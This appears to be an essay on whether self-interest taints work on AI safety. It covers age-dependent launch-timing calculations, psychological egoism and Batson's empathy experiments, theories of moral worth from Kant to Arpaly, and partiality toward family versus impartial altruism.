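Suppose that launching AI today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that waiting a year would cut this to 19%. If it goes well, it cures ageing. A person who cares only about reaching that later world has a 0.80 chance if the launch is now. If it is in a year, her chance is 0.81 multiplied by her chance of surviving the year. She should prefer to wait if:

0.81 × (1 − *d*) > 0.80

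Here *d* is her risk of dying during the year, and waiting is better for her if *d* is below about 1.2%. Bostrom gives the yearly risk for healthy people in their early twenties as 0.05–0.08%, so a 25-year-old should wait. An 80-year-old in a rich country has a risk of roughly 5%, so she should want the launch now. Most people in rich countries pass 1.2% in their sixties.

An altruist can use the same calculation with a different risk. Someone who counts every living person equally would use the share of humanity that dies in a year, about 0.8% at 170,000 deaths a day. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival would use the annual chance of extinction from causes other than AI, which the table assumes is 0.1%.

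| Whose survival counts | Yearly risk while waiting | Chance if launched now | Chance after a year's wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 25-year-old | 0.07% | 80.0% | 80.9% | Wait |
| An 80-year-old | 5% | 80.0% | 77.0% | Launch |
| Everyone now alive, on average | 0.8% | 80.0% | 80.4% | Wait |
| Humanity as a whole | 0.1% | 80.0% | 80.9% | Wait |

The 25-year-old's self-interest agrees with both kinds of altruism here, while the 80-year-old's conflicts with both. If the 80-year-old gave everyone alive equal weight, she would vote to wait a year, because about 30 million more of the people now alive would then reach the later world. Waiting would reduce her own chance of reaching it by three percentage points.

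Bostrom's formula gives the opposite answer for the whole population, as the earlier table shows for a 20% risk and 5% progress. He assumes everyone has the same 2.5% yearly risk of death, or 40 years left on average. In reality, many people are young and most of them won't die for decades, so far fewer people die in the next year than his model implies. This matters most for short delays, because today's population ages during a long one.

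If safety kept improving at the same rate, each extra year of waiting would remove less risk, while the 25-year-old's own chance of dying would rise. By around the age of 50 she would want the launch to go ahead, and might disagree with a new generation of 25-year-olds who wanted to wait.

How soon a self-interested person should want AI to launch also depends on health and wealth. A 25-year-old with a fatal illness has the same reason to hurry as the 80-year-old. Bostrom adds that poor and unhappy people have less to lose if AI goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well, so they should generally prefer an earlier date. He thinks giving extra weight to the worst-off would probably mean launching sooner. Critics who accuse AI safety researchers of class interest could extend the charge by arguing that a healthy, well-paid 30-year-old has less to lose by waiting.

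The example also leaves out people's concern for their relatives. An 80-year-old may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, but Bostrom points out that younger people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents and grandparents. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. In the example, waiting lowers the 80-year-old's chances by about 3 percentage points and raises each young person's by about 0.9. Waiting would be the better choice for her only if she cared about at least four grandchildren as much as herself.

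In those numbers, the death of a grandmother's whole family is the same kind of loss as her death alone, added up over more people. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that, unless people are purely selfish, having children can partly make up for their own mortality, but not if humanity dies out. An 80-year-old who feels this way may prefer dying for certain to gambling with her family's lives.

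The other omissions could also change the answer. If a successful launch did not cure ageing, or the cure came too late for the 80-year-old, she would be risking her last few years for very little. The example gives no value to the year spent waiting and treats every outcome as either a cure or death. It also assumes that somebody can choose the launch date and that waiting reduces the risk by one point. A badly run pause might not reduce the risk at all, in which case even the 25-year-old would have no reason to wait.

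### Private protection and disasters that spare the agent

People can also spend time and money on improving only their own chances of survival. A contributor to *Prudential implications of the most important century*, an EA Forum discussion, once thought that AI gave people a small chance of living almost forever. They decided to prioritize their brain over the rest of their body, because other organs would probably be easier to repair with future medicine. This meant eating fewer refined carbohydrates and exercising more. The contributor later came to care about other people nearly as much as about their own future self, and became less concerned with self-preservation.

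Exercise and safety work rarely conflict, since a healthy researcher can do both. But money an engineer spends on her own medical care can't also go to an AI safety group. Her self-interest favours the medical care, even if the donation would do far more good.

Cryonics, which preserves a person's body after death in the hope that later medicine can revive it, would make the conflict over timing less severe. It would let people wait for AI without giving up all hope of a longer life. One reader pointed out that the case for accepting a 97% risk of doom works just as well for cryonics. A 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, and cryonics endangers nobody else. Bostrom agreed that better cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would be a good reason to delay AI, but thought cryonics faced serious social obstacles.

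Self-interest also gives people little reason to prevent disasters that would spare them. Suppose the engineer can work either on preventing an AI from killing everyone or on preventing a small group from using AI to rule the world permanently. If she works for the company likely to end up in charge, she and her child might live comfortably under its rule. Her self-interest favours the first project, even if she could do more good with the second. A selfish person has no reason to prevent a catastrophe that will happen only after she and everyone she loves have died.

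One critic of Bostrom's paper worried that powerful people would make AI obey them and keep everyone else in servitude. For people who expect to be among the victims, such a future could be worse than death. If an 80-year-old expected this, the prospect of a long life would be a reason to fear the launch, and she might vote with the 25-year-old to wait. A young executive who expected to be one of the rulers could have an interest in launching sooner.

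## Does a self-interested motive make a good act less good?

Self-interest and altruism do not always conflict. The engineer's fear for her own life and her concern for strangers both gave her reason to change jobs, but a critic may still feel that the fear makes what she did less good. Others would say her case isn't special, because everyone who helps is ultimately being selfish.

### The claim that all helping is selfish

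Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that "no man giveth but with intention of good to himself" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*). If he was right, the engineer and her critics are all selfish.

Kraut, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates stronger and weaker versions of this view, psychological egoism. On the strongest, people want another person's good only as a means to their own. On a weaker version, people can care about others for the others' sake, but some self-interested motive is always present too. On another, people can have the same concern but never knowingly lose by acting on it. Only the strongest version would make the engineer's concern for strangers a pretence. She would readily admit to some self-interest, and Kraut thinks it would be hard to prove that anyone is free of it, since we don't know all our own motives.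 He also thinks people differ in how much they will sacrifice.

One argument for the strongest version, which Kraut builds from ideas in Plato, treats every desire as a kind of hunger. Just as a hungry person wants food in order to feel full, the engineer wants strangers to be safe in order to feel relieved. But a pill that convinced her that AI was harmless would give her that relief with far less work, and she would presumably refuse it. This is a good answer to psychological hedonism, the version of egoism on which people seek only pleasure and the avoidance of pain (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). It doesn't answer every egoist, because someone who cared only about staying alive would also refuse a pill that left her in as much danger as before.

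Butler argued that we usually get pleasure from a thing because we already wanted it. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg took this further. If the engineer feels satisfied when her test catches a dangerous system, Feinberg would ask why, since someone who didn't care whether anyone got hurt would feel no satisfaction. He also imagined a man called Jones who has an overwhelming desire to be happy but would have nothing to be happy about, because he has no curiosity and no love of nature, art or sport.

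The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson found a gap in Butler's argument. The argument shows that the desire comes before the pleasure, but a person may have that desire for the sake of a deeper one. Someone might start supporting a football team for fun. She really wants the team to win, and enjoys its victories only because she wants them, but she acquired that desire in order to have fun. Butler and Feinberg therefore haven't proved that the engineer cares about strangers for their own sake.

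*Egoism vs. Altruism* (Fieser, 2001) lists another of Feinberg's criticisms, that psychological egoism is unfalsifiable. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Pam risks her life to save Jim from a burning office building. An egoist can answer that she wanted praise or feared guilt, and can find a motive like these for any rescue. If no rescue could count against the theory, we learn nothing from it about Pam or the engineer. The theory becomes worth testing when an egoist names a particular selfish motive and predicts what people who have it will do.

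### Elaine and the electric shocks

The psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades running tests of this kind. He believes that empathy, meaning sympathy and tenderness towards someone in need, produces a real desire for that person's good. An egoist can reply that people help in order to stop feeling bad at the sight of someone suffering. Batson realised that the two explanations predict different behaviour when people are free to leave.

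In 1981 he and his colleagues asked 44 female students to watch another student, Elaine, on what they believed was closed-circuit television. Elaine was working for the researchers, and the students were watching a recording. She performed a task while apparently receiving electric shocks that she clearly found very uncomfortable. After the second trial she said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the assistant wondered aloud whether the student watching might take her place. Half the students knew that if they refused they would have to watch eight more trials, and the other half knew that they could leave. To vary empathy, the researchers gave each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, showing values and interests either very similar to the student's own or very different.

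The table gives the share of students who offered to take the shocks.

| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed unlike the student | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed like the student | 91% | 82% |

Most of the students who had little in common with Elaine left if they could, as the egoist would expect. Most of those who resembled her offered to take the shocks whether or not they could leave, although leaving would have spared them the sight of her pain. Each percentage comes from only 11 students, so the difference between 91% and 82% is one person. But Batson's team found the same pattern in several other experiments, and in 2018 McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed, with 680 people online, that empathy makes people more likely to help.

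The dispute is about why empathy leads people to help. Critics pointed out that a person can leave a room without forgetting what she saw there. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says, nobody expects to feel fine after walking out on her own mother in distress. If the students who resembled Elaine expected the memory to trouble them, they would have had a selfish reason to help. Stocks and colleagues (2009) therefore varied how easily people expected to forget the victim. Those who felt empathy helped even when they thought forgetting would be fairly easy.

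Another selfish explanation is fear of disapproval. Batson's group gave students notes from a lonely first-year student called Janet and asked whether they would spend time with her. Some students believed that Janet and the experimenter would learn of a refusal, while others returned their answers in sealed envelopes and believed nobody would know. Students who had tried to imagine Janet's feelings offered her more time in both conditions. The encyclopedia's objection is that a sealed envelope can't hide anything from God. Many people believe in a god who punishes the unkind, and the experiments don't rule out that students offered to help for this reason.

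Robert Cialdini and colleagues suggested in 1997 that people help those with whom they feel a kind of oneness, so that in a sense they are helping themselves. Participants in their study showed how close they felt to the other person by choosing between pairs of overlapping circles, and rated how readily they would say "we". But people can feel very close to someone else without believing that they are that person. Helping the other person would amount to helping oneself only if one held that belief, which May says would be delusional.

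Batson has made the strongest version of egoism look unlikely, but even ruling out every selfish explanation would not show that people help out of altruism. Some may help to uphold a principle, such as the greatest good for the greatest number, which is one of Batson's own examples. By his definition, an effective altruist who gives because that principle requires it is neither an egoist nor an altruist. Others may help out of habit or to follow their society's norms.

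When Batson's team told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", even those who felt a good deal of empathy tended to leave if they could. This suggests that their concern for the victim, even if real, had a limit. The engineer's concern for strangers may have a limit too, and a well-paid, interesting job would not reveal it.

### Warm glow

Economists met a similar puzzle in charitable giving. If donors wanted only that a cause should have enough money, each of them would give less whenever somebody else gave more. In papers from 1989 and 1990, James Andreoni proposed that people also value the act of giving, and he called what they get from it "warm glow". In his model, a person's satisfaction, or utility, depends on three things:

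*U* = *U*(*x*, *G*, *g*)

Here *x* is what she spends on herself, *G* is the total amount of the public good, and *g* is her own gift. The gift counts twice because it adds to the total and because giving it pleases her.

For a donor to AI safety, *x* is what she could have bought for herself instead, such as a new kitchen or a holiday. *G* is the safety that everyone's contributions buy together, and *g* stands for what she gets from giving, such as pride, an easier conscience or a sense of having done her part.

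Suppose a small research group has raised $150,000 and a donor plans to add $50,000. Then a foundation gives the group another $30,000. A donor who cares only about the total, and thinks $200,000 is the right amount, now gives $20,000. A donor who cares only about giving still gives $50,000. For a donor with both motives, take this example:

*U* = *x* + 100,000 ln *G* + 25,000 ln *g*

She keeps giving until another dollar would be worth as much to her spent on herself, which happens when 100,000 ÷ *G* + 25,000 ÷ *g* = 1. Before the foundation's grant she gives $50,000, and each motive accounts for half the value of her last dollar. After the grant she gives $45,000, so she does respond to the group's needs, but much less than someone who cares only about the total would.

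The model does not distinguish a donor who values *G* because safer AI protects her from one who values it because safer AI protects strangers. But averting a microdoom is worth only about $10 to the person who does it, so a donor of ordinary means who cared about *G* purely for her own survival would normally give nothing. If someone of ordinary means does give $1,000, she cares about other people, gets something out of giving, or has badly overestimated how much her gift benefits her.

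Andreoni called a person who gives only for the warm glow purely egoistic. Feinberg's question applies here too. The donor gets a glow from funding AI safety but not from paying a parking fine, presumably because she cares what the money is for. Still, wanting people to be safe is different from wanting to be the one who makes them safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar wish, to be the person who relieves a friend's suffering, that is hard to classify as selfish or altruistic. A donor can examine her motives by imagining that another funder has just filled the gap she meant to fill. If she wanted people to be safe, she should be pleased, though many donors would probably also be a little disappointed.

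### A right act and a worthy agent

Even if the engineer acted from fear alone, it would not follow that she did anything wrong. In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill held that someone who saves a drowning person does what is right, whether he acts from duty or hopes for a reward. *Moral Worth* (Arpaly, 2002) quotes a passage in which Mill wrote that motive does not affect whether an act is right, though it matters a great deal to "the worth of the agent".

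A clergyman, John Llewelyn Davies, objected with the case of a tyrant who pulls his enemy out of the sea in order to torture him. Mill replied that the tyrant has a different intention, since the rescue is only the first step of a far worse act. Mill used "motive" to mean the feeling that makes a person want to act. A man who joins the engineer's research group to steal its software has a different intention from hers, which makes his act wrong, while someone who joins for the salary and does the same work differs from her only in motive.

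Non-utilitarians can accept this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* defines ethical egoism as the view that an act is right if and only if it maximises the agent's self-interest. Even on that view, an act done purely out of kindness would be right if it served the agent best.

Immanuel Kant, who cared a great deal about motives, also distinguished whether an act is right from whether it has moral worth. In his example, a shopkeeper charges every customer a fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant didn't deny that the shopkeeper does the right thing, but he saw no moral worth in it. Arpaly calls the right act in such a case an accident, because the shopkeeper's reasons have nothing to do with what makes honesty right. That would be true even in a world where honesty was always profitable and the shopkeeper was therefore reliably honest. She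 compares the shopkeeper to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a great novel.

Kant also thought that we have a duty to preserve our own lives, but that most of us do it because we want to live, and that the anxious care we take has no moral worth. He made an exception for a man so miserable that he longs to die, but who stays alive out of duty. If the engineer changed jobs only to stay alive, Kant would say that she did what duty required, but that her act had no moral worth.

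Kant was nearly as strict about kindness. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that some people find an inner pleasure in spreading joy. He thought they deserve praise and encouragement, but that their acts have no genuine moral worth. If such a person then lost all sympathy because of his own sorrows, but kept helping out of duty, Kant thought his acts would have moral worth for the first time.

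Many readers find this hard to accept. Kraut, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a novelist who takes time from her own work to read to blind people because she wants to share her love of books. She has no duty to do it, so she can't be acting from duty, yet it seems wrong to say that her motive has no moral worth. Working on AI safety may be like this. Most people would say that someone with the right skills is free to take up such work or leave it to others. If they are right, a theory that gives credit only for doing one's duty is little help in judging those who take it up. Kraut does accept part of Kant's point. He thinks that when helping is a duty, as when a child needs to get to hospital and a stranger can easily take him, a stranger who helps only because he finds children adorable has missed something.

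### When duty and fear agree

Most of Kant's best-known examples isolate a single motive, but the engineer had several. If she also believed that someone with her training ought to help, then her sense of duty, her fear and her interest in the work all favoured the same job.

Richard Henson (1979) asked what Kant should say about such people, and found two ideas of moral worth in Kant's writings. On the first, worth is like a battle citation, which a soldier receives for winning against the odds. An act has worth only if duty had to overcome the person's other desires, so the engineer earns none by doing what she already wanted to do. On the second, worth is like a fitness report, which records that a soldier is in good order whether or not there has been a battle. An act has worth if the sense of duty was present and would have been enough to motivate it alone, even if other motives were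 also present and would have been enough too.

The fitness-report standard is much easier for the engineer to meet. Her act still has moral worth even if she is frightened, fascinated and well paid, as long as her sense of duty would have moved her without any of that.

Barbara Herman (1981) thought Henson's test was too easy. Suppose the engineer's sense of duty would have carried her into a job that paid $20,000 less, but not into one that paid $100,000 less. The safety job pays well, so she passes. If all such jobs had paid $100,000 less, she would have stayed at the software company. She did the right thing partly because the salaries happened to be good, yet she gets full credit under Henson's test. He could require that her sense of duty be strong enough in any circumstances, but then hardly anyone would pass.

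Herman proposed looking at the motive on which the person acted. The engineer may have other reasons to welcome the job, as long as her interest in acting rightly is the motive she acts on. Arpaly quotes Herman's requirement that the rightness of the act be "the non-accidental effect of the agent's concern". That concern must also limit what she does. If her tests were only helping a careless company release its systems sooner, an engineer acting from duty would stop or change course, while one acting from fear or fascination might not notice.

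Herman also defended Kant's low opinion of sympathy. She imagined a man who sees someone struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum late at night. He helps out of sympathy, but the person is a thief. Warm feelings can mislead people in AI safety too, for example when a researcher helps a friend finish a project that should not go ahead.

### The reasons that make the act right

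Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, describe a long disagreement about moral worth. Herman and others hold that an act has worth if the person does it because it is right. Arpaly and Julia Markovits hold that it has worth if the person does it because of the features that make it right. The difference matters for people who would never describe their work as a duty.

Arpaly's main example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes he is doing wrong, because everyone around him thinks that helping a slave escape is theft. He decides to turn Jim in, but when the chance comes he can't do it. On Arpaly's reading, his time with Jim has made him see Jim as a person like himself, and he acts on that without realising that it is a moral reason. He deserves praise even though he thinks he is a bad boy. Her opposite case is Ron, an extremist who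 would like to kill a woman called Tamara but spares her because she is Jewish, and he believes it is wrong to kill fellow Jews but not other people. Ron acts from what he takes to be duty, but he deserves no credit, because Tamara's ethnicity is not what makes killing her wrong.

Arpaly also mentions a student who waves a copy of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, preaches selfishness, and then loses sleep helping his classmates. Some AI safety workers say they are only trying to save themselves. If one of them spends her evenings helping other groups with research that will never benefit her career, her friends may reasonably think better of her than she thinks of herself. Madame Bovary has the opposite fault. She sews for the poor but loses interest when a new lover appears. Arpaly thinks Bovary was in love with the romance of being moral, and people can fall for the romance of saving the world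 in the same way.

Arpaly holds that how much credit a person deserves also depends on how deeply she cares. Someone who goes on helping through a severe depression deserves more than someone who helps only when nothing is troubling her, and both deserve more than someone who gives on a whim because her credit card is within reach. All three may act for the same reason, but they differ in how much it would take to stop them.

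Mixed motives are therefore not a serious problem. Arpaly describes a student who has always wanted to take calculus but doubts her ability, and who takes it because it is one of a few courses that would meet a degree requirement. She wouldn't have taken it otherwise, but it would be unfair to treat her like a classmate who doesn't want to be there. Similarly, even if the engineer would never have left the software company without being frightened, she may still deserve some credit for the concern that fear helped her act on.

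*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Markovits 2010) defends the similar view that an act is morally worthy if and only if the agent's motivating reasons "coincide with the reasons morally justifying the action" (quoted in Fearnley). Fearnley would add a test of what would have moved the agent in other circumstances, which partly returns to Henson's question.

### Is "it would save my life" a right reason?

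If the engineer's work is right because it makes eight billion deaths, including her own, less likely, then her survival is part of what makes it right. A person who works on AI safety only to save herself might therefore claim to be acting for one of the right reasons. *Moral Worth and Normative Ethics* gives this claim some support, since it argues that well-being is one of at least two things that make acts right, and that would include the engineer's own well-being.

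The claim is hard to reconcile with Markovits's view that an agent's reasons should match the reasons justifying the act in strength as well as content. The engineer's life is one of the eight billion at stake, so if saving it is most of her motivation, the match is very poor.

A further objection is that she may be responding to the wrong fact. From an impartial standpoint, her death is worth preventing because a person would die, but she is frightened because that person is herself. If she were responding to the danger as a danger to a person, she would respond in much the same way to an equal danger to her neighbour. Ron too spares a life worth sparing, but he does it because of a morally unimportant fact about that life.

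Not everyone accepts the impartial standpoint. Kraut notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that we normally expect adults to take special responsibility for their own welfare, and Kant thought we have a duty to stay alive. On such views, it matters morally that a life is one's own. But the engineer gets very little credit for this. A woman who jumps out of the way of a lorry acts rightly and for an excellent reason, but nobody admires her for it, because almost anyone would do the same. Kant's miserable man is different because it takes him effort to treat his own life as worth saving.

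Her fear adds little to her credit, then, but it need not reduce it. Arpaly distinguishes motives that are by nature opposed to morality, such as the wish to make someone suffer, from neutral ones, such as love and money, which sometimes lead people to do good and sometimes harm. Wanting to live is neutral. If the engineer cares about strangers as much as a fearless colleague does, she deserves equal credit for it. In experiments, people often rate helpers lower for having something to gain. Arpaly's account gives them a reason to do so only if the gain is a sign that the helper cares less about others.

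A utilitarian might defend the fear in another way. *Consequentialism, Moral Worth, and the Fitting/Fortunate Distinction* (2018) discusses Nathaniel Sharadin's proposal that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, should count as the right reasons whatever motives it would be best for people to have. If fear made researchers work harder, it would deserve moral credit. The post replies that a motive can be fortunate without being fitting. The engineer's fear might be lucky for everyone, but that doesn't make it a response to what is at stake for them.

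### Four versions of the engineer

The accounts give different verdicts because they depend on different facts. The table compares four versions of the engineer, all afraid of dying, and assumes that her work makes AI safer. One has no other motive. Two also care about strangers but don't think of the work as a duty, and only one of these would have changed jobs without the fear. The last has a sense of duty that would have been enough by itself to make her change jobs.

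| Account | Fear alone | Cares about strangers, enough by itself | Cares about strangers, but needed the fear | Sense of duty, enough by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill, on the act | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Battle citation | No worth | No worth | No worth | Worth only if duty had to overcome other desires |
| Fitness report | No worth | No worth | No worth | Worth |
| Herman | No worth | No worth | No worth | Worth if duty decided the matter |
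| Right reasons | Little or none | Worth | Some worth | Worth if her idea of duty is sound |

The accounts agree that acting from fear alone deserves little or no moral credit, but that fear doesn't make the act wrong. They disagree most about the woman who would have changed jobs for the sake of strangers but never thought of it as a duty. On the Kantian accounts, she is like the man who enjoys spreading joy, and deserves encouragement but no esteem. The right-reasons account gives her credit, which seems more convincing, because she is moved by the danger to strangers, and that danger is what makes the work right. But Herman's worry about the art thief also applies to her. If she cares about strangers but never asks whether her work is helping them, any good she does is partly luck.

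The engineer can't say for certain which version she is. She knows that she was frightened and that she cared about strangers, but she has never had to act on the concern without the fear. If a doctor told her that she had an incurable illness and about three years to live, AI would be a much smaller threat to her own life. If she then kept working on safety, her friends would have good evidence that she had never been doing it only for herself. If she left, they would learn less, because even someone who cares deeply about strangers may want to spend her last three years on other things.

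## Is it selfish to act for one's family, one's generation or one's species?

An engineer with three years to live might keep working on AI safety purely for her child's sake, since she would have little left to protect for herself. A critic could still call her selfish, because eight billion people are in danger and she is thinking only of her own child. Critics can say much the same about people who favour larger groups, such as those who work for everyone alive today but ignore later generations, or who work for human beings but ignore animals and AI systems that may one day be able to suffer.

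### Parents and children

In *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines*, Broad compared self-referential altruism with three simpler theories: ethical egoism, ethical altruism and neutralism. Ethical altruism, the opposite of egoism, holds in its extreme form that each person has an ultimate duty only to others. Neutralism, Broad's term for a form of impartiality, holds that everyone should aim at the greatest balance of good over bad experiences, no matter who has them.

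Broad thought that common sense accepts none of these. Most people believe that a mother should give up a good deal of her own well-being to bring her child even a moderate benefit, but that she need not give up much to bring strangers a large one. He pictured each person at the centre of a set of circles, with the most urgent obligations in the innermost and only "common humanity" in the outermost. The mother's sacrifice is altruistic because she gives up her own good for someone else's, and self-referential because the child has a special claim on her only because it is hers.

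A parent who would die for her child is not an egoist, because an egoist cares about other people only as far as they affect his own life, and nothing can affect the parent's life after she dies. Someone might object that she is sparing herself years of grief, but few parents would let their child die even if a pill could make them forget it afterwards.

Hooker (1986) argues in *Why Should I Be Moral?* that it is in our interest to care about a fairly small number of other people, and that being moral involves more than this. An engineer's love for her child isn't selfish just because it makes her life better, but it isn't evidence that she cares about anyone outside her home.

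Concern for family also does little to explain a large sacrifice. Averting one microdoom was worth about $10 to her, or $20 if she values her child's life as highly as her own. She would have to love about 50,000 people as much as herself for their safety to justify losing $500,000.

### Godwin's fire

In 1793 the English philosopher William Godwin imagined a fire in the palace of Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings Godwin expected to benefit thousands. He argued that a rescuer who could save either Fénelon or a chambermaid, but not both, should save Fénelon, even if the chambermaid was the rescuer's own wife or mother. He asked what magic there was in the word "my" that could change this.

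Suppose the engineer is in a similar fire and can carry out either her child or a colleague whose research would avert one microdoom, saving 8,000 people on average. Godwin would tell her to save the colleague.

Peter Singer, whose work helped inspire effective altruism, argued in 1972 that we should prevent something very bad whenever we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. He saw no moral difference between a child drowning in a nearby pond and one dying thousands of miles away. This principle conflicts with ordinary family life more often than Godwin's fire example does, because fires are rare. If $5,000 can save a stranger's life, it is hard to see how the engineer can justify spending it on a holiday with her child.

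Bernard Williams considered a man who can save only one of two people, one of whom is his wife. Some philosophers would defend him by saying that morality permits husbands to save their wives. Williams thought a man who needed this justification had "one thought too many", since his wife might hope he would save her simply because she was his wife. He also argued that deep attachments give people a reason to go on living at all, so a moral theory can't expect people to set them aside whenever the total good requires it. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the engineer should stop to calculate, but her case is harder than the husband's because there are 8,000 lives on the other side instead of one.

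Samuel Scheffler proposed a compromise in 1982. A person may give extra weight to her own interests and projects, but only up to a limit, *M*. She may decline to do what would be best overall if:

loss to others ≤ *M* × cost to her of doing what is best

Scheffler did not give a figure for *M*. If losing her child would be as bad for the engineer as losing her own life, she may save the child from the fire only if *M* is at least 8,000. Staying at the software company to keep her $500,000, and so failing to avert one microdoom, would require an *M* of 160,000. That sounds absurdly high, but people who keep $5,000 that could have saved a stranger need an *M* of 2,000 to justify it, at the usual value of a statistical life, and few of their friends would call them selfish. So either common sense permits much more self-preference than we usually acknowledge, or most of us do wrong without noticing.

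The case for some such permission starts from each person having only one point of view. Cottingham notes in *Ethics of self concern* that if a person's brain were destroyed, others would still have feelings, but from her own perspective all sensation and thought would be gone. This explains why her life and projects matter so much to her, but it doesn't settle how much other people may have to give up for them.

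Shelly Kagan objected that Scheffler's formula doesn't distinguish between failing to help people and harming them. If a woman may keep $10,000 that would have saved a stranger, the formula seems to let her kill a stranger to gain $10,000. Most people who like the permission would therefore add a rule against doing harm. Under such a rule, a father may help his daughter before other people's children, but he may not risk their lives by rushing a dangerous AI system to launch because it might cure her.

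Impartialists also have an explanation for why family loyalty seems so obviously right. In *Self and others*, Broad (1971) imagined a long period of conflict between societies. Societies whose members refused to make sacrifices would do badly, and those whose members sacrificed themselves as readily for outsiders as for each other would lose to less generous rivals. The survivors would strongly approve of limited altruism, whether or not it was correct. Broad concluded that the popularity of this attitude is not decisive evidence against impartiality. He also thought impartialists could approve of most parental care, because people know best what those close to them need.

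That second defence is little use to the engineer, since knowing her own child's needs does not help her test an AI system. But she hardly needs it, because work that helps prevent human extinction protects other people's children as well as her own.

### A grandfather's reasons

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, spent most of his career trying to make machines more intelligent. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he explained why he had become alarmed. He had read Stuart Russell's arguments about losing control of AI several years earlier and understood them intellectually, but he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. After ChatGPT appeared, he cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years.

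Yoshua Bengio wrote, "I have a 20-month old grandchild whom I love very much," and added that he could not dismiss the risk of catastrophe or his empathy "for him and for the multitudes" whom AI might harm. In a later interview, he said that he had shut out thoughts that threatened his self-image until the problem "exploded in my face thinking about my children, whether they would have a future" (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*).

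In the earlier account he gives more weight to what the new systems could do, and in the later one to his family. Both may be accurate. He already had an argument that AI was dangerous, and thinking about his family seems to have made him feel the danger. But people's memories of why they changed their minds aren't very reliable, and we can't infer from his case how many other researchers were moved in this way.

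Bengio's next steps are better evidence about whether his motive was selfish. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that researches AI systems without goals of their own, and gave it a board to help prevent its work from being used for domination. He told Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, that he wanted his children to have a future and a democracy to live in. He could not give them a democracy without other people benefiting too. Love for his family may have led him to the problem, but he did not look for a solution that would help only them.

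### Impartial people and their friends

Critics of impartiality often suspect that people who care about everyone equally must neglect those close to them. People tend to judge imaginary characters as less warm, less trustworthy and less desirable as friends when those characters help distant strangers before less needy friends or relatives.

Amormino, Kagel and colleagues, in *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, recruited 59 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger, 71 people who had not, and the closest friend, partner or relative of each. Participants made many choices about money. In some, they could give a sum such as $145 to the person closest to them, or split $150 equally between that person and someone more distant. The researchers paid out a tenth of the money from one randomly chosen decision.

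The kidney donors were more willing to split the money, even though this left the person closest to them with less. Yet the people closest to the donors were not significantly less satisfied with the relationship than the people closest to the other participants. In a further analysis, the satisfaction ratings were about four times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. The donors' friends and relatives were also unusually generous to distant people, which may be why they didn't mind.

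This is encouraging, but Amormino and colleagues could include only pairs in which both people agreed to take part. A donor whose marriage had ended over the operation would probably have named someone other than their spouse. The sums were also small, and losing a few dollars to a stranger is very different from losing evenings with a parent because of their work for a research group.

The donors' generosity with their own money predicted how they divided the money, but their stated moral beliefs did not. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* reports a similar gap between belief and giving among effective altruists and organ donors. Those who believed more strongly in impartial helping had more impartial attitudes, but this belief did not predict what they gave. A colleague who says she values all children equally may do no more for distant children than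 the engineer does.

### People alive now

Many arguments for preventing extinction rely on the huge number of people who might live in the future. In 2022 Scott Alexander argued that most people don't need this reasoning, because anyone under about 50 might die in an AI catastrophe along with everyone they know, and that is reason enough to prevent one. The pseudonymous writer who estimated his own risk of dying from AI that year agreed. He complained that people who came to AI safety through longtermism got stuck in debates about future people and tiny probabilities, and that the longtermist label made the danger seem abstract and remote.

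People inside the industry now also describe AI as a danger to people alive today. In The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had just left Anthropic, accuses AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He may be wrong about the risk, but he says that those building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

A danger can be worth preventing without being the best use of a donor's money. In *Existential risk as common cause*, Leech argues that people with very different values should all want to prevent extinction, since even someone who cares only about art needs people to exist to enjoy it. He exempts egoists and people who think their duties to those close to them outweigh their duties to any number of distant others. He considered exempting people with person-affecting views, but decided that even a 1% chance of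 extinction within a lifetime might be enough to oblige them to act.

One commenter disagreed, citing an estimate that reducing existential risk costs $100,000 for each present life saved, against $3,500 for malaria nets. Another cited a figure of between $3 and $1,000 per life for AI safety. These estimates are several years old and differ widely. If the first is right, a donor who counts only people alive now should buy the nets, which save about 29 times as many lives for the same money. A donor should prefer to reduce existential risk only if she thinks future people matter, in total, more than about 28 times as much as everyone alive today. If the second is right, AI safety is the better choice even if future people count for nothing.

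The pseudonymous writer doubted that AI safety was obviously the top priority on a person-affecting view. He expected it to be the top priority if the long-term future was worth perhaps two to ten times as much as the present, but on the $100,000 estimate that would not be enough. A longtermist who replied to Alexander thought that any agreement between people who care about the present and people who care about the distant future was fragile. As more money goes into reducing risk, the cheapest opportunities will disappear, and the two groups may then want to fund different things.

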